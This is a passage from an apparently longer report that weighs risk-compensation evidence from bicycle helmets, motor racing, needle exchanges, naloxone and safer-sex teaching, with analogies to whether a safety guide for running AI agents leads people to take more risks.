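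*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found strong evidence in accident data that a major racing safety rule led to more accidents on the track and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. Better equipment inside a car protects the driver but not a mechanic standing beside it. A sandbox can create the same division between an agent's owner and outsiders.

### Who wears a helmet

Researchers have studied bicycle helmets more directly than seat belts, but many of their studies don't answer whether helmets make people take more risk. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies with original data. It found that 18 didn't support risk compensation, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same British laboratory, supported it. In ten of the 23, people who wore helmets behaved more safely than people who didn't.

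Only three of the 23 studies measured how the same cyclists rode with and without a helmet, so the count is weaker evidence than it seems. The others mostly compared different people. In a survey of 112,843 schoolchildren, for example, those who didn't wear helmets scored 31.5% higher on a scale of drinking, smoking, skipping school and bullying. That difference is evidence about which children wear helmets, but it is almost no evidence about how a child who doesn't wear one would act after putting one on.

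Comparing people who wear helmets with people who don't can hide compensation completely. Suppose a careful cyclist rides a little faster after buying a helmet but still stops at red lights, while a reckless cyclist without a helmet may run every light. Comparing the two would suggest that helmets make people ride more safely, even though the careful cyclist became slightly less careful after buying one. *Examining the Effects of Motorcyclist Risk Behavior and Protective Behavior*, published in July 2026, found that motorcyclists who used more protection had fewer crashes. It attributes this mainly to cautious people being more likely to wear the gear, since helmets mostly reduce injuries and don't prevent crashes.

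Selection can also work the other way, with people who face more danger choosing more protection. Among 6,745 injured cyclists in the Australian state of New South Wales, helmet wearers were less likely to have been drunk or to have disobeyed a traffic signal, but more likely to have been riding on roads with high speed limits. The helmet may have given them the confidence to use those roads, but it is just as plausible that people who already used them saw more need for a helmet. In Bordeaux, men who chose to wear a helmet on a borrowed bicycle averaged 19.2 km/h, compared with 16.8 km/h for men without helmets. This difference appeared only in areas where cyclists generally rode slowly, and there was no difference among women.

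A law that makes everyone wear a helmet avoids much of this problem. After New South Wales made helmets compulsory, helmet use among cyclists aged 16 and over rose from 25% in 1990 to 77% in 1991. Observers found that cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often than before, though some of the more careless cyclists may have stopped riding, which could explain some of the improvement. Esmaeilikia and colleagues left the report of these observations out of their count because it had not been peer reviewed, but it bears on the question more directly than many of the studies they included.

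Some research links helmets to more risk-taking. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, an Israeli study, cites two examples in its literature review. In one survey, cyclists who always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often. In other research, motorcyclists with helmets tended to speed, after the researchers adjusted for how aware they were of the risk. Both findings compare people who made different choices about helmets, so other differences between those people could explain the results. The same is true of the studies that point the other way.

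### What happens when people change their habits

The three studies that observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet all come from Aslak Fyhri and colleagues in Norway. In *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (2011), Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg had 35 volunteers ride 0.4 kilometres downhill. Without a helmet, people who were used to wearing one rode more slowly and said they felt less safe, while the others rode at about the same speed either way. Fyhri and Phillips found the same pattern in 2013 with 27 cyclists, whom they asked to ride one-handed to magnify any effect of the helmet.

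The Norwegian researchers took these results as support for risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues counted them as evidence against it, because slowing down after taking a helmet off doesn't show that putting one on makes people speed up. This objection is only partly convincing, since anyone who rides more slowly without a helmet rides faster with one. But habitual wearers may slow down because they feel exposed without a helmet, as many drivers do without a belt, and this needn't mean that they sped up when they first bought one.

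The cyclists who weren't used to helmets matter more for safety advice, because helmet campaigns try to reach them. Wearing a helmet had no clear effect on their speed, but they might have sped up later, once they trusted it. Fyhri and colleagues tested this in 2018 by giving such cyclists time to get used to a helmet and then taking it away. Their speed still didn't fall. This is fairly good evidence that cyclists don't speed up as they get used to a helmet, although it can't rule out changes over years or in other behaviour, such as choosing busier roads.

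### Helmets in the laboratory

The best-known experiment in favour of compensation used a balloon game rather than cycling. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told 80 people that a device would track their eye movements. They attached it at random to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, so participants had no reason to think of the helmet as protection. Participants then pressed a button to inflate a balloon on a screen. Each press added to their imaginary winnings, but they lost the winnings from that balloon if it burst.

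People in helmets pressed the button an average of 40 times on the balloons that didn't burst, compared with 31 times for people in caps. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences. Gamble and Walker suggested that wearing a helmet unconsciously reminds people of safety, which makes them bolder even about risks a helmet can't reduce. If that applied to software, a user who had installed a sandbox might become careless about dangers outside it, such as a fraudulent email.

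There are good reasons to doubt this finding. Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, pointed out that the experimenters knew the study's purpose and spent a good deal of time adjusting each participant's headgear, so they could have unintentionally conveyed what they expected. The original study's paper also doesn't say where the participants came from. If they were students who knew of the laboratory's well-publicised work on helmets, some may have guessed the purpose too.

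Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to repeat the result with 40 people and a different game. In each round, players chose between a gamble paying 11 cents or nothing and a safer gamble with the same average payout. The helmet group did not take more risks overall or score higher on thrill-seeking. They chose the risky gamble about half the time whatever the alternative was, while the other group chose it less often when the alternative was very safe. Against the safest alternative, the helmet group chose the risky gamble 49% of the time, compared with 26% for the other group. The study was small and at best partially supports the earlier result.

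Even a solid laboratory result might be weak evidence about injuries. Schmidt and colleagues explain that 64 presses give the highest expected winnings in the balloon game. Both of Gamble and Walker's groups pressed fewer times than that, and the helmet moved people closer to the best strategy. In Schmidt's game, risky choices did not reduce winnings on average. Neither game could hurt anyone, so neither can show whether a helmet makes people accept a greater risk of injury.

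Walker's earlier work raises a similar measurement problem. In a study published in 2007, he rode a bicycle and found that drivers left him less room when he wore a helmet, as though they were compensating for his protection. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, a re-analysis of his data, found no link between wearing a helmet and being passed closer than a metre. According to Esmaeilikia and colleagues, the difference appeared only among drivers who passed more than two metres away, where a few centimetres hardly matter.

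### Helmet laws and the number of cyclists

Helmet laws are one of the few cases in this research where protection might change how many people take part in a risky activity, in this case by discouraging them from cycling. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that cycling may decline after a law, though not necessarily for long, and that surveys find other factors much more important in people's decisions to cycle. A compulsory helmet adds some cost and bother to every trip, but a voluntary guide to running an AI agent imposes no such burden, because readers can be encouraged to use an agent and ignore the precautions. The helmet evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that a guide would reduce adoption.

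A change in who cycles can also look like risk compensation. Fyhri and colleagues surveyed 1,504 Norwegian bicycle owners in 2008 and concluded that if helmet laws seem to achieve little, the reason is more likely a change in who cycles than riskier riding. Suppose 1% of a town's 800 cautious cyclists are injured each year, and 5% of its 200 fast ones. That makes 18 injuries, or 1.8% of cyclists. If a helmet law leads 300 of the cautious cyclists to give up cycling, helmets do nothing, and everyone else rides as before, injuries fall to 15 but the injury rate rises to 2.1%.

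In the same way, a guide for AI agents that attracted many careful new users could look better than it is, because the incident rate per user would fall even as the number of incidents rose.

### When people compensate

In 2000, James Hedlund reviewed the research on risk compensation and concluded that it occurs in some settings but not others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) lists the four factors he thought mattered: how visible the protection is, how much effect people think it has, how much reason they have to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation. These factors fit the contrast between racing and ordinary travel quite well.

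A racing driver can gain a lot by taking more risk, because a few hundredths of a second can decide a race, and fear of a crash is one of the main things holding the driver back. Most commuters and cyclists are held back mainly by things other than danger. Driving more aggressively would save most commuters only a few minutes, and traffic often prevents even that. A cyclist's speed depends largely on hills and fitness.

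In *Misapplying moral hazard* (2019), the political scientist Christopher Adolph says he doesn't expect a modest reduction in the risk of death or severe disability to make people reckless, because no belt or insurance policy can make up for those losses, and particularly when recklessness gains people so little. He accepts that insurance can encourage recklessness with money, since a payout can fully replace what was lost. Racing drivers show that fear of injury doesn't always stop people from taking more risk when they are better protected. Still, Adolph's argument suggests that protection might increase risk-taking more with AI agents than with cars, because many of the possible losses are financial and some fall on an employer.

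Visibility is also a reason to expect compensation here. Gamble and Walker quote Hedlund's rule that people won't compensate for a safety measure they don't know about. Someone who has spent an evening following a guide to build a sandbox knows about it, and may well overrate it. They also have a lot to gain from giving the agent more access, so if they had been holding back out of caution, their situation looks more like racing than commuting.

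Even so, the racing evidence suggests a limit to the damage this would do. Maness's figures indicate that drivers kept more than half of their extra safety, despite a strong incentive to offset it by taking more risk. If agent users respond about as strongly, a guide that makes each use much safer should still reduce harm among people who already run agents. It could raise total harm if it attracted enough new users, but traffic research provides very little evidence about that. Nearly all of these studies measure the intensity effect among people who were already driving, racing or cycling, and few people can have started driving because cars had seat belts.

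## Do needle exchanges and naloxone increase drug use?

Most of the evidence suggests that needle exchanges reduce HIV without leading people to inject more, and that naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, saves lives without making users more reckless. The main exception is a 2022 study of American counties, which found that HIV fell but opioid deaths rose after needle exchanges opened. Researchers disagree about whether the exchanges caused the rise. Needle exchanges and naloxone resemble safer-use guidance more closely than seat belts do, because opponents have long feared that they would attract new users as well as make existing users less careful.

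### What exchanges provide and what critics feared

A needle exchange gives people who inject drugs sterile needles and syringes and collects used ones. This gives them less reason to share needles, which can spread HIV and hepatitis C. The kits usually include swabs and a container for used needles, according to McKenna's review of the research for the R Street Institute, an American think tank. The economist Analisa Packham (2022) reports in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* that nearly all American exchanges offer HIV testing and referrals to treatment, and that 82% give out more syringes than a client brings back. Many have since added services, and by 2021 more than 90% provided naloxone and over 30% provided medication for opioid dependence on site, according to *State and Local Syringe Distribution Laws and the Presence of Syringe Services*.

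Packham describes three ways an exchange might increase drug use. Free equipment makes injecting cheaper. Clients meet other users, who may introduce them to new drugs and suppliers. Opening an exchange may also suggest that the county will police drug use leniently, which could attract users from nearby.

The fear of signalling approval of drug use shaped American law. When New York City launched a pilot exchange in 1988, opponents accused its health commissioner of a genocidal campaign against black residents, and Congress banned federal funding for exchanges the same year, according to *America’s syringe exchanges might be killing drug users*, a 2022 Economist article. The government relaxed the ban after 181 people caught HIV in Scott County, Indiana, which has fewer than 24,000 residents. Federal money could then pay an exchange's staff but still couldn't buy the needles, which *Harm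 reduction in the USA* describes as keeping the ban's "symbolic content".

### Infections

The evidence that needle exchanges reduce HIV infection is fairly strong. Aspinall and colleagues (2014) pooled 12 studies and estimated that exchanges reduced the risk of infection by about a third, though the margin of error just included no effect. In the six better studies, the reduction was 58% and unlikely to be due to chance.

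Hepatitis C is harder to prevent, partly because it passes more easily between people who share equipment. In their Cochrane review, Platt and colleagues (2017) found no clear benefit from exchanges alone when they combined studies from different regions. In the European studies, however, a plentiful supply of needles was associated with a reduction of about three quarters in the risk of infection. They found a similar reduction where people had both plenty of needles and substitution treatment such as methadone.

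A natural experiment in the country of Georgia supports the idea that clean needles reduce sharing. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on illicit drug supply* followed people who used drugs through the 2020 lockdown. They shared equipment more when sterile supplies became hard to get, then stopped once supplies returned. Because the same people changed their behaviour twice, differences between careful and careless users can't easily explain the result.

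Early research in Canada seemed to show the opposite. In Montreal, Bruneau and colleagues (1997) found about eight new HIV infections a year per 100 exchange users, compared with three per 100 non-users. Strathdee and colleagues (1997) described an HIV outbreak in Vancouver, where nearly everyone in their study had used the city's large exchange.

Selection could produce these results even if the exchanges were working. People in Montreal could also buy needles at pharmacies, so the exchange probably attracted those who were poorest or needed the most needles. Many users in both cities injected cocaine, which wears off quickly, so some people inject it many times a day. Suppose such a person has a 12% yearly risk of HIV without an exchange and 8% with one, while someone who injects less often and uses a pharmacy has a 3% risk. Exchange users will be infected at more than twice the rate of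 pharmacy users, even though the exchange has cut their risk by a third. In Vancouver, Schechter and colleagues (1999) found that frequent visitors to the exchange were younger, had less stable housing and injected cocaine more, and that these differences largely explained their higher infection rate.

An AI lab could make the same mistake by comparing people who have read its security guide with people who haven't, because users with the riskiest setups may be the most likely to look for advice.

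### Injecting, new users and treatment

Older studies mostly found no increase in drug use. Packham acknowledges that reviews by the US General Accounting Office in 1993 and the World Health Organization in 2004 found no link between needle exchanges and how much existing users took or how many people started using. *Caring for Patients With Opioid Use Disorder*, a more recent review for doctors, also reports that exchanges reduce infection without making people inject more often.

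Watters and colleagues (1994) surveyed people who injected drugs in San Francisco before and after an exchange opened. Between 1986 and 1992, the typical number of injections fell from 1.9 to 0.7 a day, and the share of people who had only recently started injecting fell from 3% to 1%. If the exchange had attracted many new injectors, the surveys should have shown it. But there was no comparison city, so injecting might have fallen even faster without the exchange. Packham also objects that much of the older research used small samples, relied on users' own reports, and often didn't account for people who dropped out.

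Supporters often argue that exchanges *reduce* drug use. *Blame Overdoses on Syringe Programs?* (Siegel, 2022) quotes official American claims that new clients are five times more likely to enter treatment and three times more likely to stop using drugs than people who don't use exchanges. These figures come largely from a Seattle study by Hagan and colleagues (2000). Drug War Facts' *Closure of Syringe Service Programs Increases Risk of Rebound HIV Outbreaks* quotes a passage reporting that former exchange users were more likely than people who had never used one to report injecting substantially less.

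The comparison with former exchange users is weak evidence, because people who stop injecting no longer need needles and so stop going to the exchange. The treatment figure is somewhat better evidence because it concerns new clients, but people who seek out a health service may already be readier to get help. At an exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1% of clients accepted a referral to treatment, and Packham found no rise in treatment admissions in urban areas after exchanges opened. The Seattle study makes a large increase in drug use among clients look unlikely, but it provides little evidence about people who never went to the exchange.

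### What teenagers made of an exchange

People who don't use drugs are the right group for testing whether a needle exchange signals approval of drug use. *Impact of needle exchange programs on adolescent perceptions about illicit drug use* (Marx et al., 2001) surveyed high-school students in Baltimore, where an exchange had opened in 1994, and found little sign that the exchange made drug use seem more acceptable or attractive to them.

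This is some of the most direct evidence against the approval argument, but it consists of teenagers' opinions, and they may not know or admit what influences them. An exchange also associates drugs with illness, used needles and people in visible difficulty, which could put teenagers off even if the city appears to tolerate injecting. A setup guide from a well-known software company lacks that deterrent and may make an AI agent look like an ordinary product that needs careful configuration.

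### Packham's county study

Packham used death certificates and official HIV records rather than users' own accounts. She identified 86 exchanges that opened in 79 American counties between 2009 and 2016, and compared changes in HIV and drug deaths in those counties with changes in counties without an exchange. This method assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends if no exchange had opened. Her preferred version also accounts for changes that affect a whole state in a given year, such as a new drug law.

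The table gives her estimates per 100,000 people per year, with 95% ranges worked out from her standard errors.

| Outcome | Average rate | Estimated change after an exchange opened | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV diagnoses | 6.2 | 1.0 fewer (15%) | 0.2 to 1.8 fewer |
| Opioid deaths | 9.8 | 2.1 more (22%) | 0.3 to 3.9 more |
| Opioid deaths in urban counties | 9.5 | 1.4 more (15%) | 0.7 fewer to 3.5 more |
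| Opioid deaths in rural counties | 10.0 | 2.5 more (25%) | 0 to 5.0 more |

If the exchanges caused both changes, they probably did more harm than good in these years, since HIV is now treatable and the extra deaths outnumber the infections avoided. Packham found the largest increases in deaths where exchanges opened from 2013 onwards, after the very strong opioid fentanyl had reached the United States. A clean needle prevents infection but doesn't make fentanyl safer. Even a small increase in injecting could therefore cause more deaths than it would have in the 1990s, when drugs were weaker and HIV was usually fatal.

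Packham also emphasises that the effect was largest in rural areas, where treatment is scarce. That difference is uncertain, because the urban and rural ranges overlap almost completely.

Packham ran the analysis 105 ways and found an increase in opioid deaths every time, and the increase was statistically significant at the 5% level in 76 of them. Deaths from traffic accidents and alcohol didn't rise, so the counties weren't becoming more dangerous in general. Arrests for possessing opioids rose by 13% to 28%, and emergency visits for opioids also increased in states where exchanges opened. Packham reads these as signs of more drug use, but she had no direct measure of how often people injected.

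### Did the exchanges cause the deaths?

Critics have argued that Packham's counties were heading for more deaths anyway. Helen Clark's *Needle and syringe programmes save lives* (2023), a reply to The Economist's article on the study, points to "survivor bias". Packham built her list mainly from a 2017 directory, which would miss exchanges that opened and closed before then. If exchanges last longest where drug problems are growing, the surviving ones will appear to cause deaths. This bias could affect her result, but she found only two closures before her study period ended, so many others would have to be unrecorded for it to explain the result.

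McKenna adds that some exchanges had operated unofficially before their recorded opening dates. The inaccurate dates should mostly hide any effect an exchange had, and wouldn't by themselves make deaths rise after the official opening.

McKenna's point about fentanyl is more serious. Fentanyl reached different places at different times, and local health workers often knew about it early. Suppose it arrives in a county in 2014 and officials respond by opening an exchange that year. Fentanyl causes deaths to rise, but the study attributes the increase to the exchange. In her *FAQ*, Packham replies that the two groups of counties had similar trends before the exchanges opened and that she adjusted for other differences. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because this county would also have had a similar trend until 2014. McKenna notes that deaths jumped in the same year exchanges opened,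 which fits a response to a crisis better than a gradual change in habits.

However, Packham got broadly similar results when she compared counties that opened exchanges with the counties bordering them. Fentanyl presumably reached neighbouring counties at roughly the same time, so this comparison partly accounts for its effect. Critics also tend to accept her finding on HIV, although it was less stable than her finding on opioid deaths. Only 24 of the 105 HIV estimates were statistically significant even at the looser 10% level, compared with 86 for opioid deaths. Anyone who accepts the HIV finding but rejects the one on opioid deaths needs a reason that applies only to overdoses, such as the local arrival of fentanyl.

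The size of the increase is another reason for doubt. If exchange clients account for a quarter of a county's opioid deaths, their own death rate would have to rise by almost 90% to raise the county's total by 22%. Free needles seem unlikely to cause a rise that large, though new contacts who introduced clients to fentanyl might come closer to causing it. The lowest figure in Packham's range would require a rise of only about 13%.

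Packham's study is a good reason not to assume that exchanges never increase drug use, but it is weaker evidence that these exchanges caused a fifth more opioid deaths. It also provides little evidence about programmes that now supply much more help with overdoses, since she reports that just over half of exchanges provided naloxone in the period she studied. County Health Rankings' *Syringe services programs*, a guide to the evidence for American health policies, lists lower HIV rates as an expected benefit of exchanges, but less drug use and fewer overdose deaths only as potential benefits.

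### Naloxone

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose within minutes if somebody gives it in time. Its critics argue that people may take larger doses or stronger drugs if an overdose is less likely to kill them, which is the same kind of argument Peltzman made about cars. Naloxone also keeps alive people who may go on using opioids, so total drug use can increase even if nobody takes more risks.

In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, the economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee (2018) compared American states before and after laws made naloxone easier to get. They found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, and no overall fall in opioid deaths. Results varied by region, with deaths rising by 14% in the Midwest. They interpreted these results as consistent with riskier drug use.

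Studies of programmes that actually hand out naloxone usually show better results. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths*, a systematic review, covers a study of Massachusetts communities in which overdose death rates were 27% lower where programmes had trained some people and 46% lower where they had trained more. *Evaluation of a large-scale health department naloxone distribution program* reports that opioid deaths in Hamilton County, Ohio, fell from 679 in the two years before a large programme began to 609 in the next two. The Ohio result is much weaker because the typical monthly number of deaths did not clearly change.

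Researchers have also looked directly for reckless behaviour. Tse and colleagues (2022), in *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, reviewed studies of moral hazard and found no evidence that supplying naloxone increased opioid use or overdoses. In one small study, described in *Can we prevent drug related deaths by training opioid users*, participants used less heroin six months after training, perhaps because the course and the experience of reviving someone had frightened them. However, small studies of volunteers can miss changes in the wider population, and people may misreport their drug use to the programme that trained them.

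The same review describes a subtler kind of compensation. People trained to use naloxone called emergency services in 10% to 31% of overdoses, while untrained witnesses called in 30% to 50%. Fear of arrest explains part of this, but so does confidence in reviving the victim. Trained people seem to have treated naloxone partly as a substitute for an ambulance, which is risky because naloxone can wear off before the opioid does.

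### Why the naloxone studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as an increase in naloxone. A law can make naloxone legal to obtain without getting much of it to drug users. The specialists interviewed for *Expert views on state-level naloxone access laws* expected only modest benefits from pharmacy-based laws because of cost, stigma and the difficulty of reaching the people most at risk. Abouk, Pacula and Powell (2019) found that fatal overdoses fell by about a third within a few years in states that let pharmacists supply naloxone on their own authority, while weaker laws had little effect. A study that averages the effects of all these laws can therefore find no benefit even if naloxone works well when people have it.

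Emergency visits may rise because more people overdose, or because people who would have died at home now reach hospital alive, as Packham notes about her own hospital data. Fewer deaths and more visits would suggest that naloxone was saving lives, whereas a rise in both, as in the Midwest, is more worrying.

Timing makes the effects of naloxone laws hard to measure, as it does for exchanges. States often passed these laws when overdoses were already increasing, which can make the laws look harmful, and fentanyl hit some regions much earlier than others. Local studies may instead overstate the benefit, because communities that organise a good naloxone programme may be doing other useful things as well. Together, the studies make it likely that naloxone saves lives when it reaches users, but they are less able to rule out a small increase in risk-taking that cancels part of the benefit.

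### What happens when services open or close

In a trial reported in Newsroom America's *Mobile Medical Units Cut Deaths by 71% Among People Who Inject Drugs* (2026), 409 people in five American cities received either help finding local services or the same help plus HIV and addiction care in a mobile clinic. The mobile clinic group had 71% fewer deaths. The two groups didn't differ in their use of addiction medication or HIV-prevention pills, so it is unclear what reduced deaths. The trial tested a wider package than needle exchange, but it does not support the idea that making services easier to reach leads to more deaths.

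In March 2025 the Canadian province of Alberta closed a site in Red Deer where people could use drugs under supervision. If such services keep people using drugs, closing one might push them into treatment. Researchers at a provincial agency compared 381 of the site's clients with 300 clients of a site in Lethbridge that stayed open. The share of Red Deer clients receiving medication for opioid dependence in a given week rose from 9.9% before Alberta announced the closure to 16.1% after it, while in Lethbridge the share rose from 12.0% to 14.4%, according to CATIE, a Canadian health information service. Hospital admissions rose slightly in Red Deer, and the researchers detected no change in deaths or ambulance calls.

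The study can't show that closing the site was safe. The Ontario Drug Policy Research Network's *Critical Appraisal* (2026) points out that only 11 clients died in the 26 weeks before and after the closure, and that ambulance calls would have had to nearly double for the study to detect a change. A mobile addiction clinic had also opened in the site's car park a few months before the closure, which could explain the increase in treatment. The Red Deer Advocate (2026) reported that ambulance calls for opioids rose drastically across the city after the closure. But the closure may not explain that rise, because carfentanil, an extremely strong opioid, was present in 4% of Red Deer's drug deaths in 2024 and 36% in 2025.

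New restrictions in the United States may eventually provide better evidence about needle exchanges. In November 2026 voters in Lewiston, Maine, limited exchanges to giving out one syringe for each one returned (Steinmetz, 2026, *Health experts warn of preventable deaths and infections after vote*). That month *LA County pauses syringe and pipe handouts at Skid Row services hub* (Schrank, 2026) reported that Los Angeles County had stopped supplying needles at one site during a growing HIV cluster. If exchanges increase drug use, injecting should fall in these places compared with similar places that keep their programmes.

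Most estimates of the effects of closing exchanges so far come from models. A model of federal funding cuts, described in *New Study Projects Thousands of Preventable Deaths* (Pieters, 2026), projects up to 39,600 extra deaths among people who inject drugs over five years. Projections like this show how large the harm could be, but they can't test for compensation because the modellers have to assume how people will respond.

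### Dependence and the take-up effect

Most people who visit a needle exchange already inject, and many depend on the drug, so they face withdrawal if they stop and may use a dirty needle if they can't get a clean one. A free needle therefore changes how they inject much more than whether they inject. According to The Economist, Don Des Jarlais, a researcher at New York University, argues that moral hazard is inconceivable here because people with addictions don't respond to incentives as others do. That seems too strong, because even dependent users choose how much to take, which drug to buy and whether to use alone. But dependence limits how many extra users an exchange can create.

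Unlike a person dependent on heroin, an employee who is curious about OpenClaw can put off installing it for months without going into withdrawal. A guide that saves several hours of setup may persuade them to go ahead, whereas getting a needle was never a major obstacle to using heroin. Exchanges also serve people who bring in used needles, while a published guide reaches anyone who searches for it, including people who haven't decided whether to run an agent.

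How much a guide increases use depends heavily on how many users would have gone ahead anyway. If 95 of every 100 people running an agent after a guide appears would have run one without it, the guide has increased use by about 5%. If only 60 would have, it has increased use by about 67%. The drug research mostly covers populations closer to the first case, so its fairly reassuring results on take-up may not apply to software that people can easily do without.

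## Does providing condoms or teaching safer sex lead to more sex?

Teaching teenagers about safer sex may lead some to start having sex sooner, but in the best trials it also reduced pregnancies. Programmes that mainly hand out condoms have had more mixed results. Men in one Ugandan community reported more sexual partners after a condom campaign, and teenage births rose in American counties where schools began giving out condoms.

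Research on condoms and sex education is more relevant to the question about AI agents than research on seat belts or needle exchanges. Much of it tests information, which, like a web page about sandboxes, works only if people act on it. Some studies compare advice to abstain with advice on safer sex for those who don't. Many of the teenagers studied had never had sex, so researchers could see whether the advice led them to start.

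### A Kenyan trial of two kinds of advice

In 2001, Kenya added HIV to its primary-school curriculum, with advice to abstain from sex and no mention of condoms. The official textbook included the instructions "Avoid Sex" and "Say NO to sex before marriage". *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information?* (Dupas, 2011) compared this teaching with a lesson about which partners were most likely to have HIV.

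The trial covered 328 primary schools in two rural districts. Half of the schools, picked at random, each sent three teachers for training in the official course. In 71 schools, also picked at random, a charity worker gave the eighth graders, who were about 15, a single 40-minute lesson. The class watched a cartoon about "sugar daddies", older men who offer girls money or gifts for sex. The charity worker then wrote the HIV rates for each age group in the nearby city of Kisumu on the blackboard. The rate was 4% among boys aged 15 to 19, 13% among men in their early twenties and 28% among men in their late twenties. Before the lesson, only 29% of the girls knew that men over 25 were more likely to have HIV than teenage boys.

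Following government policy, the visitor answered questions about condoms but didn't raise the subject. Teachers in about half of the 71 schools had also taken the official training. Pupils there heard that they should wait until marriage, but also that older men are the most dangerous partners, which is close to conditional advice.

Over the next year, 5.4% of girls in schools without the lesson became pregnant or had a child. The lesson cut that rate by 1.5 percentage points, or 28%, while the abstinence training had no detectable effect. The table scales Dupas's estimates to 100 pregnancies in the comparison schools.

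| Father of the child | Comparison schools | After the lesson on partners' risk | After the abstinence training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than five years older than the girl | 48 | 18 | 61 |
| Up to five years older | 52 | 54 | 50 |
| All pregnancies | 100 | 72 | 111 |

The whole reduction came from pregnancies with older men. These estimates are imprecise, partly because Dupas knew the father's age for fewer than 140 pregnancies. The overall fall is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the data are compatible with a reduction from 3% to 52%. The fall in pregnancies with older men is more certain, at 29% or more. Dupas can't rule out a rise of up to 45% in pregnancies with boys of similar age. The apparent increase after the abstinence training could easily be due to chance.

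The abstinence course did reach pupils. Teachers in the trained schools were 50% more likely to have mentioned HIV in the previous week, and their pupils later knew more about it. Dupas suggests that a course recommending abstinence until marriage gives girls no reason to delay marrying and having children.

### More sex but fewer pregnancies

The lesson may also have led more teenagers to have sex. Seven to nine months later, Dupas surveyed pupils who had gone on to secondary school. About 29% of girls who had the lesson said they had ever had sex, compared with 19% of girls who didn't have it. For boys, the figures were about 65% and 52%. Boys who had the lesson were also more likely to report sex with several partners (about 32% against 22%), but girls were not.

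This looks like the take-up effect that opponents of safer-use guidance fear. Girls learned that boys their own age were much less likely than the average man to have HIV, and some who would otherwise have abstained seem to have had sex. But the girls seem to have chosen safer partners. Among girls with a regular partner, the share whose partner was more than five years older fell from 7.4% to almost zero. Reported condom use also rose among sexually active girls, though this could be due to chance.

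Part of the reported increase in sex may not be real. The same charity gave the lesson and ran the survey, so pupils who had already discussed sex with its staff may have answered more honestly.

If the survey is right, the number of sexually active girls rose by about half. For pregnancies still to fall by 28%, the risk per sexually active girl would have to fall by slightly more than half. This calculation is only illustrative, because the two figures describe different groups, and the girls in secondary school were richer and had more to lose from a pregnancy. But it shows how large an increase in take-up good advice could offset.

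Pregnancies are also an imperfect measure of HIV risk. Infections in this age group were too rare for Dupas to compare, and some girls may have ended pregnancies by teenage boys, which would hide unprotected sex. Illegal abortions in Kenya are often dangerous, so Dupas checked for this by comparing deaths between the groups. She found no difference, but calls the test extremely coarse.

The lesson may have shifted some of the risk to younger girls. It was taught only to eighth-graders, and Dupas raises the possibility that men whom the eighth-grade girls turned down approached seventh-graders at the same schools instead. Among seventh-graders who became pregnant, those at schools that had hosted the lesson were 17 percentage points more likely to have a partner more than ten years older. The evidence is thin, because the corresponding difference for partners more than five years older could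 be due to chance. Still, advice could plausibly protect the people who hear it while shifting the danger to others.

### The same lesson in Botswana

In 2014 and 2015, researchers in Botswana repeated the Kenyan lesson and tested whether it matters who teaches it. *The messenger matters* (Angrist and Anabwani, 2026) analyses results from 343 schools. In some schools, chosen at random, young adults taught a one-hour version of the lesson. In others, the schools' own guidance teachers, who were 20 years older on average, were supposed to teach it. The remaining schools kept the usual curriculum, which emphasised abstinence, but more than 80% of students in Botswana had never heard of that curriculum. The trial therefore compares the lesson more with very little teaching than with a vigorous abstinence campaign.

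About 0.49% of girls in the comparison schools became pregnant in a year. The rate was 42% lower in schools where young adults taught the lesson, and about the same in schools where teachers were responsible for it. If the three groups had equal numbers of girls, the 42% reduction means about 22 pregnancies instead of 38. With so few pregnancies, the true effect could be close to zero.

Angrist and Anabwani suspect that students ignored the teachers or even reacted against them. But teachers seem to have been less likely to give the lesson at all, which may be a simpler explanation for much of the gap. Immediately after the lesson, the share of girls who knew that men in their forties were most likely to have HIV had risen by 44 percentage points among those assigned to young adults, but by only 17 points among those assigned to teachers. Teachers who did give the lesson changed beliefs about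 as much as the young adults did. If teachers reached about 40% as many girls, the lesson should have reduced pregnancies in their schools by roughly 17%, which the trial was probably too small to distinguish from no effect.

The Botswana result also makes the Kenyan one harder to interpret. A charity worker taught Dupas's lesson on partners, while teachers taught the abstinence course, so pupils may have responded partly to the visitor. Dupas argues convincingly that a general scare about HIV can't explain why girls moved from older partners to younger ones. But neither trial had a young visitor teach abstinence, so neither completely separates the effect of the advice from the effect of the person giving it.

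The results from Botswana on whether the lesson led to more sex point in the opposite direction from Kenya's. *Revealing a safer sex option to reduce HIV risk* (Angrist, Matshaba and colleagues, 2019) appears to report on the same trial, leaving out the schools where teachers gave the lesson. In junior secondary schools, girls who had the lesson were 21% less likely than other girls to say they had ever had sex, and 21% less likely to report more than one partner. They were no more likely to have tried to use a condom. Across all the girls, including those in primary school, the differences in sexual activity were smaller and could be due to chance.

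Angrist and colleagues also divided the schools by what pupils had believed before the lesson. Pregnancies fell by more than 60% in schools where pupils had tended to overestimate the risk from teenage boys, and hardly at all elsewhere. If reassurance were harmful, it should have done the most harm in the schools where the lesson corrected an exaggerated fear. The comparison was exploratory, but it is one of the few direct tests of whether it does harm to tell people that an activity is safer than they thought.

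### Condom workshops in Uganda

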